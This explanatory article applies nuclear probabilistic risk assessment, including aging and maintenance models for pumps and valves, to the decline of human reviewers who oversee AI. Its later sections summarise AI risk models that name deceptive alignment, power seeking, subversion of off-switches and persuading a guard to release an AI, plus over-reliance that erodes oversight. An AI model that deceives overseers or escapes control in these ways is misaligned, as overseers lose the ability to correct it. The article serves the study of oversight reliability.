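# Modeling human oversight of AI as an aging safety barrier: what nuclear risk assessment offers

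## Risk assessment, safety barriers and human oversight of AI

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a way of calculating how often a complex installation will have an accident. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, work out which safety equipment would have to fail for each event to cause one, and combine the probabilities of the events and failures. The method is standard in nuclear safety, where some organizations call it probabilistic safety assessment (PSA).

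Human oversight of AI means people approving, monitoring or reviewing what an AI system does, with the power to stop or correct it. Like a reactor's safety equipment, it is a barrier meant to stop a hazard from causing harm. A barrier can be a valve, a containment wall or a person who reads an AI system's output before it takes effect. Each has a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed. For a reviewer, this is the miss probability, the chance of passing an error when one is present.

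Nuclear analysts have methods for calculating how much risk equipment wear adds and how much of that risk maintenance removes. People who review AI systems may also get worse over time, through routine, pressure to work faster or loss of skill. Whether the same methods can describe that decline depends first on how they work.

### From initiating event to accident frequency

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* distinguishes three levels of analysis. Level 1 estimates the frequency of accidents that damage the reactor core, known as the core damage frequency (CDF). Level 2 traces those accidents to releases of radioactivity, and Level 3 traces the releases to injuries and contaminated land. Level 1 already includes all the methods relevant to barriers.

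Suppose that a reactor loses its normal supply of cooling water once every ten years on average, a frequency of 0.1 per year. That loss is the initiating event. An emergency pumping system should then start by itself, and it fails on 1 demand in 100. If it does fail, the operators should start a backup cooling system by hand, and that fails on 1 demand in 20. (These are invented figures, and a real plant has many more systems.) An event tree lays out the possible paths:

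| Path after the loss of cooling water | Frequency per year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency system works | 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 | Safe |
| Emergency system fails, backup works | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.00095 | Safe |
| Both fail | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00005 | Core damage |

Only the last path damages the core, so this initiating event contributes 0.00005 accidents per year, or one in 20,000 years. The analyst does the same for every other initiating event and adds up the frequencies of all the paths that end in core damage to get the CDF.

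The analyst derives the figure of 1 in 100 from a fault tree, which starts from the failure of the whole emergency system and works down to the parts that could cause it. Suppose the system fails if the pump does not start (probability 0.005), a valve sticks shut (0.004) or the electrical supply is dead (0.001). Because these probabilities are small, the analyst can add them, which gives 0.010. Where several parts must fail together, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. The International Atomic Energy Agency's technical document *Safety Aspects of Nuclear Power Plant Ageing* (1990) calls a combination of component failures that defeats the required systems a "cutset", and the sum of all the cutsets approximates the risk of the plant.

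Multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities works only if the barriers fail independently. Suppose that the backup system and the emergency pump share an electrical supply. A supply failure, which has a probability of 0.001, would disable both. That probability alone is twice the 0.0005 that multiplication gave for both barriers failing. The estimated accident frequency rises to about 0.00014 per year, nearly three times the first estimate, although no single part has become less reliable. The failure of several barriers for one shared reason is called a common-cause failure, and analysts who overlook one can badly underestimate the risk.

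The inputs for real plants come from operating records. Idaho National Laboratory pools data on American reactors, with one update covering 2006 to 2020, and the NRC uses the results in its own plant models. Each input is a probability distribution, so the calculation propagates the uncertainty about a failure rate as well as the rate itself. The IAEA document includes operator actions and errors of omission alongside pumps and valves, so human barriers are already familiar to nuclear analysts.

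### Failures that nobody notices

An emergency pump sits idle for almost all of its life, so a failure such as a seized bearing stays hidden until staff test the pump or an emergency requires it. The chance that the pump has already failed when an emergency occurs therefore depends on how often staff test it.

Let λ be the failure rate, in failures per year, and T the time between tests, in years. Assume that every test finds any failure there is, that staff repair it at once, and that λ does not change. Then at a time t after the last test, the probability that the pump has failed is

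q(t) = 1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λt

The approximation is good while λt stays below about 0.1. So the probability climbs in a nearly straight line, from zero just after one test to λT just before the next. An emergency can come at any point in between, which makes the average height of the line the useful number, and that is half its peak:

average unavailability = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

If the pump in the example has a failure rate of 0.04 per year (one failure in 25 years) and is tested every three months, its average unavailability is 0.04 × 0.25 / 2 = 0.005, the figure in the fault tree. If it is tested only once a year, its unavailability rises to 0.02, the emergency system fails on 2.5% of demands instead of 1%, and the accident frequency (with independent power supplies) rises from 0.00005 to 0.000125 per year. The pump's failure rate is unchanged, but a failure now goes undiscovered for six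 months on average instead of about six weeks.

By the formula alone, constant testing would give the lowest unavailability, but tests also do harm. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list failures that the test itself causes, defects it introduces that lead to a failure later, and mix-ups in which staff disconnect or test the wrong component. A pump may also be out of service during its test. If each test removes it from service for a time τ, its average unavailability becomes roughly λT/2 + τ/T, which is lowest when T = √(2τ/λ). With a four-hour test, the best interval for this pump is about eight weeks.

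All of this assumes that the failure rate λ is constant. Engineers often draw a component's failure rate over its life as a "bathtub" curve, which falls during burn-in, stays nearly flat for a long period, and rises as the part wears out. Standard PRA assumes the component stays in the flat period. A pump in its thirtieth year therefore gets the same λ as one in its fifth, and its calculated unavailability never gets worse as long as staff keep to the test schedule. In aging PSA, analysts let λ rise with age.

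Risk assessments usually treat human error as constant too. The IAEA document describes a method for ranking components by how much their aging would add to plant risk. Some components rarely fail through wear, and their unavailability comes mainly from constant contributions. The document gives human error as an example of these. The method therefore gives such components zero sensitivity to aging by construction. This simplification may be fair for a drilled and licensed control-room crew, but it is much less obviously fair for someone who has approved an AI system's output several hundred times in a week.

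### What people do when they oversee AI

People can oversee an AI system before, during or after it acts. With approval, the system proposes an action and waits for someone to agree. For example, an engineer permits a command that a coding agent has drafted, or a radiologist signs off a report. With monitoring, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can halt it or take over. With review, someone examines what the system has already done, by auditing logs or hearing an appeal against an automated decision. These are usually called human in the loop, on the loop and after the loop, respectively.

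In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a broad working definition of human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when they judge that a risk calls for it. They describe oversight as a safety layer within a larger system for managing risk, and would judge its effectiveness by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm, as a nuclear analyst would judge any other barrier. They also point out that several groups often have to share the work. For example, a radiologist corrects one patient's report, a developer watches for falling accuracy across thousands of reports and retrains the system, and a compliance officer can insist that the retraining happens.

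Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, think that what regulators tend to call oversight covers two different things. They use "control" for operational measures that act before or during operation to prevent a failure. "Oversight" either comes after the fact or belongs to policy and governance, and it works by detecting failures, repairing the damage or giving people a reason to avoid the next one. They call the two together "supervision". On this account, oversight can prevent harm only by triggering a control. For example, an alarm that flags an anomaly prevents harm only if somebody can then stop the system.

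The line between oversight and control is not always sharp, as they admit. An inspector who rejects faulty goods at the end of an automated production line may be overseeing the line or acting as the control component of a larger system, depending on where management draws the boundary. The broad use of "oversight" is also established, including in EU law. But the distinction is useful in a risk calculation because it separates measures that can be placed on an event tree from those that cannot. A reviewer who must approve an action stands between the hazard and the harm, and could replace the operators in the reactor example with a miss probability of 0.05. An audit of last month's logs cannot stop last month's accident, except where the harm is reversible, as when a bank recovers a fraudulent payment. It can reveal a fault in the AI system or a reviewer who has been approving everything,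 and in that role it is more like the quarterly pump test than the pump.

Manheim and Homewood also criticize human barriers that exist mainly on paper. A person whose job is to approve a predetermined decision only makes an automated process look supervised. Some systems act too fast for anyone to intervene, and others are too hard to follow. They argue that real-time oversight of AI-written changes to complex software is not meaningful, since even the software's developers often do not understand what a change will do. They list alert fatigue, boredom, routinization and skill atrophy among the ways human control fails. Several of these take time to develop, so a test on an operator's first day would miss them.

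### What EU law requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act legally requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as consolidated in July 2026, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider builds some measures into the system and specifies others for the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to put in place.

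Under the article, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and bring the system to a safe halt. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces at a distance, a deployer may act on a match only after at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though national or EU law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. This two-person rule is a form of redundancy, which nuclear engineers also use, and it likewise protects less when failures are not independent. If each person wrongly confirms 1 false match in 10, both would confirm 1 in 100 if their errors were independent, but their errors are not independent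 when they look at the same blurred photograph and the same high confidence score from the machine.

Article 14's requirements concern the design of the system and what that design enables people to do. It sets no acceptable miss probability and no schedule for checking whether the overseers still catch errors, so an organization could meet the requirements at installation and learn nothing about how its reviewers perform two years later.

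Nor does the article bind anyone yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date an amending law took effect, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It left the wording of Article 14 alone and moved the dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometrics, hiring and credit scoring.
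- 2 August 2028 for AI that falls under the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, such as AI in medical devices.

Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were late, and most still are. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the rest as in development.

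### Does a reviewer age like a pump?

A nuclear analyst assessing an AI approval step would ask how often the AI system makes a dangerous error, how often the reviewer misses one, and how long a slump in the reviewer's performance could go unnoticed. If these values were constant, the arithmetic would be the same as for a pump. But they may change over time, perhaps too irregularly to calculate. Nobody appears to have published an aging model of AI oversight, so applying the pump equations to reviewers is only an illustration for now.

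There are four views on how to handle the aging of human oversight. One is to model it directly, with a miss probability that rises over time and with training and rest as maintenance that lowers it. A more cautious approach is to measure reviewers often and restore their performance when it slips, without trying to forecast the decline years ahead. A third view is that the decline may come from the organization, whose budgets, targets and habits can weaken all its barriers together. If so, no failure rate for a single reviewer will capture it. The most pessimistic approach is to give human oversight little credit for reducing risk from the start, so that aging has little effect on the risk estimate.

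## How nuclear analysts calculate the effect of aging and maintenance

A constant failure rate was a reasonable assumption while American reactors were young. By the mid-1980s the oldest were aging, and the NRC expected their owners to ask to run them beyond their original 40-year licenses. Its Nuclear Plant Aging Research program studied how valves, pumps, cables and diesel generators degrade, how staff could detect the damage in time, and what maintenance would limit it. Vora's *NRC Research Program on Plant Aging* (1993), a catalog of the program's reports, is mostly about hardware. For example, researchers took two electric motors that had driven fans outdoors for 12 years and shook them to see how they would behave in an earthquake.

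Analysts need to know how much a part's aging affects public risk, as well as how the part degrades. In April 1987 Harold Denton, who ran the NRC's Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, asked the researchers what aging did to public risk and how far maintenance or replacement would reduce it. Five years later Eric Beckjord, the NRC's research director, sent that office an account of the resulting method. *Transmittal of Research Information Letter* (Beckjord, 1992) names William Vesely, of the contractor Science Applications International Corporation, as the method's principal investigator.

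### A failure rate that rises with age

Vesely's linear aging model has a constant term and a term that grows with age:

λ(t) = λ₀ + αt

Here λ₀ is the rate of random failures, which is the same at any age, and α is the aging factor, the yearly increase in the failure rate. The IAEA document gives a generic aging factor for motor-driven pumps of about 0.0084 per year per year. The emergency pump in the earlier example had a failure rate of 0.04 per year. With this aging factor and no maintenance, its rate would rise to about 0.12 per year after ten years and 0.29 after thirty.

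The straight line approximates the wear-out end of the bathtub curve. If wear begins only after some minimum age, the analyst can start the line there. Fitting a more flexible curve requires each component's age at failure, which the industry's failure records often lacked. An analyst can estimate α from just the total failure rate, the share of failures caused by aging, and the average age at which those failures happened.

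The model also gives the most likely age at first aging failure, 1/√α. With the IAEA's generic factors, this is about 4 years for an emergency diesel generator, 11 for a motor-driven pump and 160 for a hand-operated valve. According to the IAEA document, the linear model was generally consistent with the data in about ten statistical tests and was accurate enough for risk work, where the right order of magnitude usually suffices. For one kind of corrosion, later NRC research instead used a PRA that included a physical model of how the metal wall thins.

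### The expert panel of 1987

To use the model for a whole plant, analysts needed an aging factor for every important kind of component. Many of these factors came from an expert panel. In 1986 the NRC set up the Technical Integration Review Group for Aging and Life Extension (TIRGALEX), which listed the structures and components that deserved study. Eight specialists met for three days in November 1987 to rank them, and *Prioritization of TIRGALEX Recommended Components for Further Aging Research* (Levy, Wreathall and colleagues, 1988) reports the results.

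For components that appeared in existing risk assessments, the panel began with aging factors that analysts had calculated from more than 2,000 failure records. It kept most of these and changed others. Where there were no data, the panel relied on judgment. For some components, it estimated how many failures were likely in 40 years and calculated the aging factor that would produce that number. It ranked others by how fast it thought they aged and chose factors to fit the ranking.

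The panel then estimated how much each component's aging would add to the core damage frequency:

added risk = N × α × L²/2

N is the component's importance to plant risk, and L is how long it ages before somebody renews it. The square comes from the linear model, in which the failure rate due to aging is αt, and integrating that from age zero to age L gives αL²/2.

L is usually longer than the interval between inspections, because an inspection may not reveal aging and a repair may not fix it. To estimate L, the panel divided the inspection interval by the probability of detecting the aging and the probability of then repairing it. For example, it assumed that staff inspected relays every 6 months, with a 20% chance of detecting the aging and a 90% chance of then fixing it. L is therefore 6 / (0.2 × 0.9), or about 33 months. Because the formula squares L, the relay's aging adds about 31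 times as much risk as it would with perfect inspection and repair.

The panel judged that existing inspections were effective at detecting aging in fewer than a quarter of the components. Many routine tests show only that a component works at the time of the test. The highest-risk group also included cables, connectors and small safety-related pipes, which the risk assessments used by the panel had left out.

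In notes under several of their tables, Levy and colleagues warned readers to use only the relative positions of the components and not to base later studies on the numbers. The warning was justified, because the panel's aging factor for motor-operated valves comes to about 0.032 per year, per year, nearly five times the generic figure in the IAEA document. Later analysts used the panel's numbers anyway because they had no better ones.

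Vesely's method keeps the aging model separate from the plant's PRA, so an analyst can test different aging factors and maintenance schedules without rebuilding the PRA. The NRC's *Evaluations of core melt frequency effects due to component aging and maintenance* (1990) applied the method to two existing PRAs. For given aging factors, core melt frequency was very sensitive to the testing and maintenance program, so a forecast of aging also requires a model of maintenance.

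### How much age maintenance removes

A thirty-year-old pump may behave like a much younger one if its owners have looked after it. Analysts therefore replace calendar age in the linear model with effective age, w, the age the pump behaves as if it had:

λ = λ₀ + αw

*Ageing PSA incorporating effectiveness of maintenance and testing* (Martón, Sánchez and Martorell, 2015) presents two rules for calculating w. Both depend on maintenance effectiveness, ε, a number from 0 to 1. ε is 0 for a repair that only gets a failed pump running again, leaving it "as bad as old", and 1 for a replacement, which makes it "as good as new". Preventive maintenance falls in between.

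Under proportional age reduction, each round of maintenance removes a share ε of the age gained since the previous round. If staff maintain the pump every M years, it gains M years in each interval and loses εM, so its effective age grows by (1 − ε)M per round. Just after round number m, its effective age is

w = m(1 − ε)M

The average is M/2 higher during the next interval. Unless maintenance is perfect, effective age grows as long as the pump is in use.

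Under proportional age setback, maintenance removes a share ε of all the age the pump has when the work begins, including what earlier rounds left behind. Suppose its effective age just after one round is w. By the next round it has reached w + M, and the work reduces this to (1 − ε)(w + M). An older pump loses more years in each round, so eventually a round removes exactly the M years gained since the last one. At that point w is the same after every round:

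w = (1 − ε)(w + M)

Solving for w gives M(1/ε − 1). The average over the following interval is again M/2 higher:

average age = M(1/ε − 1) + M/2 = M(1/ε − 1/2)

The table compares the two rules for a pump that staff maintain every 18 months with an effectiveness of 0.6.

| Rounds of maintenance | Calendar age (years) | Effective age after maintenance, age reduction (years) | Effective age after maintenance, age setback (years) |
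|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.20 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 3.00 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 30.0 | 12.00 | 1.00 |

Given the same maintenance schedule and effectiveness, the pump's effective age after thirty years is 12 years under age reduction but 1 year under age setback. With the IAEA's aging factor, its average failure rate over the next interval would be about 0.15 per year under age reduction and 0.055 under age setback, compared with 0.04 when new.

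According to Martón and colleagues, the right rule depends on the component, the way it fails and the kind of maintenance. Age reduction fits damage that becomes permanent if one round of maintenance doesn't repair it, and age setback fits damage that the next round can still repair. Anyone modeling human reviewers would have to make the same choice, because a refresher course might restore only what a reviewer has lost since the last course, or also recover older losses.

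A single effectiveness number also doesn't show how the component's condition changes. *Risk-Based Maintenance Modeling* (Vesely and Rezos, 1995) uses a Markov model, in which a component moves between states at given rates. One state is "degraded", meaning the component still works but is closer to failing. Maintenance can return a degraded component to good condition, but it also takes the component out of service for a while. Using data from the plant's maintenance logs, the analyst can then look for the maintenance interval that keeps the component available for the most time.

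### Failures that a test does not find

The earlier formula for average unavailability, λT/2, assumed that every test finds every failure, but real tests can miss some. In a routine test, staff may check that a valve responds to a signal without running the full flow of water through it. Plants therefore also carry out full functional tests, typically about every 18 months, when the reactor is shut down for refueling.

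Martón and colleagues split the failure rate accordingly. Let c be the coverage of the routine test, and let d be the share of the remaining failures that the full functional test finds. If the routine test takes place every T years, the full test every F years, and staff replace the component after L years, its average unavailability from hidden failures is

½λ [cT + (1 − c)dF + (1 − c)(1 − d)L]

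Each term in the brackets is a share of the failures multiplied by the longest time they can stay hidden. A failure that no test detects stays hidden until the component is replaced or an emergency reveals it.

With perfect tests every three months, the original pump's unavailability was 0.005. Suppose instead that the routine test finds 60% of failures, a full test every 18 months finds 95% of the rest, and the pump stays in the plant for 40 years.

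| Hidden failures | Share of all failures | Longest time hidden | Contribution to unavailability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine test finds them | 60% | 3 months | 0.003 |
| Only the full test finds them | 38% | 18 months | 0.011 |
| No test finds them | 2% | 40 years | 0.016 |

The total is about 0.03, six times the original figure. More than half of it comes from the 2% of failures that no test finds, and more frequent testing would not reduce that part.

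Tests also leave a component's age unchanged. If a pump fails a test, an ordinary repair gets it working again but leaves it "as bad as old", meaning as likely to fail as it was just before it broke. Testing shortens the time that failures stay hidden, while preventive maintenance makes failures less frequent. The full calculation also includes the time the component is out of service for testing, maintenance, repair or replacement.

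### From a component to the plant

A rise in one component's unavailability matters only as much as the plant depends on that component. To measure this dependence, the analyst calculates the core damage frequency twice, once with the component certain to fail and once with it certain to work. The difference is its Birnbaum importance, B. If the component's unavailability rises by Δu, then

ΔCDF = B × Δu

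In the earlier example, the plant lost its normal cooling water 0.1 times per year and the backup system failed on 1 demand in 20. If the pump were certain to fail, losing the normal cooling water would cause 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 accidents per year. If the pump were certain to work, the other parts of the emergency system could still fail, with a combined probability of 0.005, so there would be 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.005 = 0.000025 accidents per year. B is therefore almost exactly 0.005 per year.

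After thirty years of aging under the age reduction rule, the pump's failure rate rises to about 0.15 per year. The routine test still has a coverage of 0.6, and we assume for simplicity that the full test finds every failure the routine test misses. The pump's unavailability is then about 0.055, and the accident frequency rises from 0.00005 to about 0.0003 per year, a sixfold increase from one pump. Aging and poor test coverage amplify each other's effect because the higher failure rate multiplies the whole bracket in the formula.

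An easier way to bring aging into a risk assessment is to rerun the standard calculation every few years with failure rates from recent operating records. Martón and colleagues note that many countries require such updates, and that they often limit the error from assuming constant rates. But this approach does not track the age of each component, so an analyst cannot use it to compare maintenance programs.

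### A valve near the end of its design life

Martón and colleagues applied the full calculation to one motor-operated valve in a pressurized water reactor. The valve controls the flow of emergency feedwater to the steam generators, and its failure to stay open was among the largest contributors to core damage in the reactor's existing PSA. They calculated how much the valve's aging would raise the CDF over the last ten years of the plant's design life, using the age reduction rule for maintenance.

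| Calculation | Rise in CDF over ten years (accidents per million years) |
|---|---|
| Standard PSA, constant failure rate | 0 |
| Aging only | 3.35 |
| Aging and maintenance | 1.20 |
| Aging, maintenance and test coverage (reference case) | 1.76 |
| Reference case, but maintenance every 6 months instead of 18 | 1.08 |
| Reference case, but maintenance effectiveness 0.9 instead of 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Reference case, but routine tests every month instead of every 3 months | 1.51 |
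| Reference case, but test coverage 0.9 instead of 0.6 | 0.82 |

For comparison, the plant's core damage frequency in the standard probabilistic safety assessment was 9.42 per million years. Leaving out maintenance nearly doubled the estimated effect of aging. Including maintenance but assuming perfect tests made the estimate about a third too small.

Testing three times as often reduced the aging effect by only 14%. Raising test coverage from 0.6 to 0.9 reduced it by 53%, and raising maintenance effectiveness by the same amount reduced it by 74%. The NRC's guidelines classify a rise in risk of less than one per million years as very small. Only the improvements in coverage and effectiveness brought the rise for the valve below that threshold.

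The formulas explain most of this. In the reference case, the average longest time that a failure can stay hidden is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 18 = 9 months. Failures that wait for the full test contribute 7.2 of those months, so running the routine tests monthly only shortens the average to 7.8 months. Raising the coverage to 0.9 instead shortens it to 4.5 months. With maintenance effectiveness raised to 0.9, the valve keeps a tenth of the age it gains instead of four tenths, so the aging effect should fall by about 75%, as it did.

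The benefit of more frequent maintenance is harder to explain. Under the age reduction rule, the valve's effective age grows 40% as fast as calendar time, no matter how often staff maintain it. The equations therefore predict almost no benefit from moving to six-monthly maintenance, but the paper's table shows a 39% fall.

The text gives an aging factor of 4.11 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour per hour, but the data table gives 4.11 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is ten times as large. The table is probably right, because its value matches the TIRGALEX panel's after a change of units. An error in this factor would change the size of every aging effect but not how the effects compare, since the same factor multiplies them all.

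The printed rises in CDF also do not always equal the difference between the printed averages at the start and end of the period. With monthly tests, the averages are 9.36 and 11.9 per million years, a difference of 2.54, but the printed rise is 1.51. With the higher maintenance effectiveness, the difference is 0.8 and the printed rise is 0.45. Better maintenance and better coverage outperform monthly testing on either set of figures, so that ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages.

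### Two valves that age together

The valve study modeled aging in one component and left the rest of the plant unchanged. In a real plant everything ages at once, and the method Beckjord described in 1992 adds a term for pairs of components. One of his examples is a pair of air-operated valves in a boiling water reactor, in the system that supplies cooling water to essential equipment.

When new, each valve had an unavailability of 0.001. The analysts assumed that staff would keep to the existing test schedule, and estimated that aging would add 0.29 on average over the plant's 40-year life. For one valve aging alone, the calculation is the one used for the pump. The valve's importance was 0.0000368 per year, so

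0.0000368 × 0.29 ≈ 0.000011 per year

or 11 accidents per million years. For the two valves aging together, the analysts used a joint importance of 0.00134 per year, which measures how much the plant suffers when both are unavailable:

0.00134 × 0.29 × 0.29 ≈ 0.00011 per year

When both valves age together, they add 110 accidents per million years beyond their separate effects, ten times the effect of either valve alone. An analyst who let each valve age in turn and added up the results would find 22 accidents per million years and miss the other 110.

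This is because the importance of one valve depends on the condition of the other. If only one ages, its failures usually do little harm, because the other is available 99.9% of the time. If both age, each valve's chance of being unavailable rises about 290-fold, from 0.001 to 0.291, and the chance that both are unavailable at once rises about 85,000-fold, from one in a million to about 0.085.

This can happen without a common-cause failure. The two valves can still fail independently, so their failure probabilities still multiply, but both probabilities have grown. Similarly, if two human reviewers both became more likely to miss problems over the same years, the second reviewer would add less protection than a calculation based on their first month would suggest, even if the two never influenced each other.

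However, how much joint aging dominates depends on the aging factor. If the true increase in each valve's unavailability were 0.029, a tenth of the estimate, each valve alone would add about 1.1 accidents per million years, a tenth as many as before. The joint term multiplies the two valves' increases together, so it would shrink a hundredfold, also to about 1.1.

Beckjord limited how analysts should use the method because the experts' aging rates from 1988 were very uncertain and few plants had their own. Every application needed an analysis of how the results changed with the aging data, and the method was most meaningful for ranking components. *Prioritization of TIRGALEX Recommended Components* had included a similar warning.

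One remedy is to estimate aging from a plant's own history. *Aging data analysis and risk assessment*, another report from the NRC's aging program, used maintenance requests from the emergency feedwater system of an older reactor. The analysts first tested whether failure rates were rising. They then fitted linear and curved trends, with confidence intervals, and fed the results into a PRA. The NRC's catalog recommends the approach for extending present trends into the near future, which is much less ambitious than forecasting decades of decline. Whole-plant forecasts have remained uncommon. When the Canadian nuclear regulator, the CNSC, reported one of the first, it described worldwide experience with aging PSA as limited.

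## View: oversight can be modeled as a barrier that ages

An analyst who includes human oversight in a risk calculation has to assign it a failure probability. Keeping that probability constant for years amounts to setting the aging factor to zero, which is a forecast that needs as much justification as any other. AI risk analysts already work with barriers and failure probabilities, so an aging model would mainly let those probabilities change over time.

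### A bowtie model of losing control

*Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI* (June 2026) directly applies the tools of nuclear risk assessment to AI. It uses a bowtie diagram, which has an accident in the middle, the threats that could cause it on the left, the consequences on the right, and barriers along every path. The accident here is humans losing control of advanced AI by 2070. The six threats are recursive self-improvement, power seeking, deceptive alignment (when an AI system only appears to share its developers' goals), the lock-in of bad values, subversion of off-switches, and malicious misuse.

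Each threat has a base probability and each barrier a probability of failure on demand, mostly between 0.3 and 0.8. For deceptive alignment, the central estimate of the base probability is 0.20. Three barriers stand in its way: training AI systems to accept correction (which fails with probability 0.60), interpretability and monitoring (0.50), and alignment techniques that keep working as AI improves (0.45). This path therefore contributes

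0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.027

or 2.7 percentage points. With central estimates throughout, the six paths add up to 12.4%. The paper's simulation, which draws every input from a range, gives a median of 12.8%, and 90% of its runs fall between 11.3% and 14.4%.

That interval is far too narrow given how little anyone knows about the subject. The simulation draws each input independently, so high and low draws tend to cancel out. It treats limits on computing power, which appear on three of the six paths, as three unrelated barriers. Many of the inputs are also loose inferences. For example, the failure probability for isolating an AI system rests partly on role-playing games in which one player tries to persuade another, who plays the guard, to let the AI out.

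The model includes human oversight, meaning people's ability to override an AI system's decisions, as a barrier against economic breakdown with a failure probability of 0.55. But neither this probability nor any other barrier's changes between 2027 and 2069.

If every barrier on the left side of the diagram became 20% more likely to fail, 0.50 would become 0.60. A path with three barriers would become 1.2³ = 1.73 times as likely, and the total would rise from 12.4% to 20.8%. The paper's sensitivity analysis varies one group of barriers at a time, and no group changes the total by more than about a tenth. As with the two aging valves, most of the danger comes from barriers weakening together.

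### Where time enters other AI risk models

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general framework, with a spreadsheet workbook for applying it. Assessors break each route to harm into steps and estimate how likely each step is, given the ones before it. For a misuse scenario, they might multiply the probability that an AI system has a dangerous capability, the probability that somebody then misuses it, and the probability that the misuse does harm. Because there is little historical data on AI accidents, assessors choose from probability bands a factor of ten wide, such as 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. They can use the failure rates of human oversight as evidence when estimating a step's probability.

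Every final likelihood in an assessment applies to one fixed period, such as one year or five. Wisakanto and colleagues recognize that AI risks change over time, and they argue that standard calculations of the mean time between failures are insufficient for AI because an AI system can fail in new ways. Their list of ways that harm spreads includes "accumulation", in which small harms add up, and "entrainment", in which people become locked into using a system. In one example, doctors adapt their practice to an AI system whose diagnoses are biased, and the bias spreads.

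Their main remedy is to repeat the assessment. An organization decides in advance what will trigger a new one, such as a major model update or a scheduled review, and tracks indicators of whether each control still performs as expected. This resembles rerunning a nuclear PRA every few years with recent failure rates. An analyst could use this method to record a decline in oversight, but it has no equation for the decline and no term for how much retraining would reverse it.

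Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, isolate the quantity that an aging model needs. They write the expected loss from one decision as

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the AI system fails, and E[S | H] is the average severity of harm when it occurs. The middle term is the probability that a failure leads to harm at automation level A, where A runs from 0 to 1. Under the paper's assumptions, this equals the probability that a faulty output takes effect. If a person has to approve every output, it is the probability that the reviewer misses a faulty one.

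In their invented example, a lender uses AI to decide 1,000 credit applications a month. The AI fails on 3% of them, and each failure that gets through costs $50,000. With almost no human involvement, 85% of failures get through and the expected loss is $1,275,000 a month. With human reviewers who catch 85% of failures, the expected loss falls to $225,000. If the reviewers cost $100,000, the lender is $950,000 a month better off.

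Suppose the reviewers' miss probability then doubled over several years, from 0.15 to 0.30. The expected loss would also double, to $450,000 a month, but the reviewers would still be worth their cost until they missed about 78% of failures. A lender that checked only whether oversight paid for itself could therefore overlook a large decline in the reviewers' performance.

Srivastava and Sah's formula can represent this kind of decline. They set A to the highest of three scores, which measure the system's authority to decide, how hard it is for people to override it, and how slowly they detect failures. If a reviewer stopped checking, the detection score would move toward 1 and raise A, even though a human still nominally approved every loan. But they treat A as a choice made at deployment, and their equations have no time variable. They also leave it to future research to measure how the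 probability of harm depends on A.

*Dynamical models of AI governability*, from the nonprofit AI research group EleutherAI, is closer to an aging model. It tracks the amounts of cooperative and uncooperative AI labor over time. Its rates include how much misbehavior the available safeguards cover and how quickly they correct it, which correspond roughly to test coverage and repair time. But its main output is the amount of uncooperative AI labor, so it forecasts the hazard rather than the condition of the people guarding against it, which an aging model would forecast.

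### Safeguards that weaken before any harm

Aging is most dangerous when a barrier weakens while nothing visibly goes wrong. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen at an AI developer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper reviews one that Google DeepMind published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro and identifies "precursor pathways", which weaken a company's safeguards before anything causes serious harm. One of these pathways requires only that staff rely increasingly on the AI system, even if the system never misbehaves.

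In this account, teams begin by using AI for low-risk work such as unit tests and documentation. The model does well, so they give it more autonomy and tasks that senior engineers used to do, with less and less supervision. In the final stage, the model writes most of the new software or runs large parts of the research on new models. The staff no longer understand the system well enough to notice when something is wrong, and they lose practical control of it even if the model is still trying to do what they want.

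Over-reliance would be a familiar kind of problem to a nuclear analyst. Like corrosion in a reactor, it raises the failure probabilities of existing barriers without adding a new initiating event to the event tree. A later fault that the staff would once have caught is then more likely to get through.

Barrett and colleagues call this pathway highly plausible where robust oversight is missing. They base that on reasoning about how organizations behave, and had no data on how closely Google DeepMind's staff check their models. Their account therefore supports the claim that oversight weakens, but gives no rate. It also suggests that calendar time is a poor measure of the barrier's age, because the model's good record drives the decline. Oversight should age faster in a team that hands over new tasks every month than in one that has kept the same division of labor for years.

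### Matching the parameters

To use the nuclear equations, an analyst would need to match each term to some feature of human oversight. The table illustrates one possible set of matches.

| Nuclear term | Example in a reactor | Counterpart in AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating event | Loss of normal cooling water | The AI system makes a dangerous error |
| Hidden failure | A standby pump has seized | A reviewer has silently stopped checking |
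| Failure rate | Pump failures per year | Lapses per reviewer per year |
| Test | Starting the pump | An audit, for example with known errors placed among the real cases |
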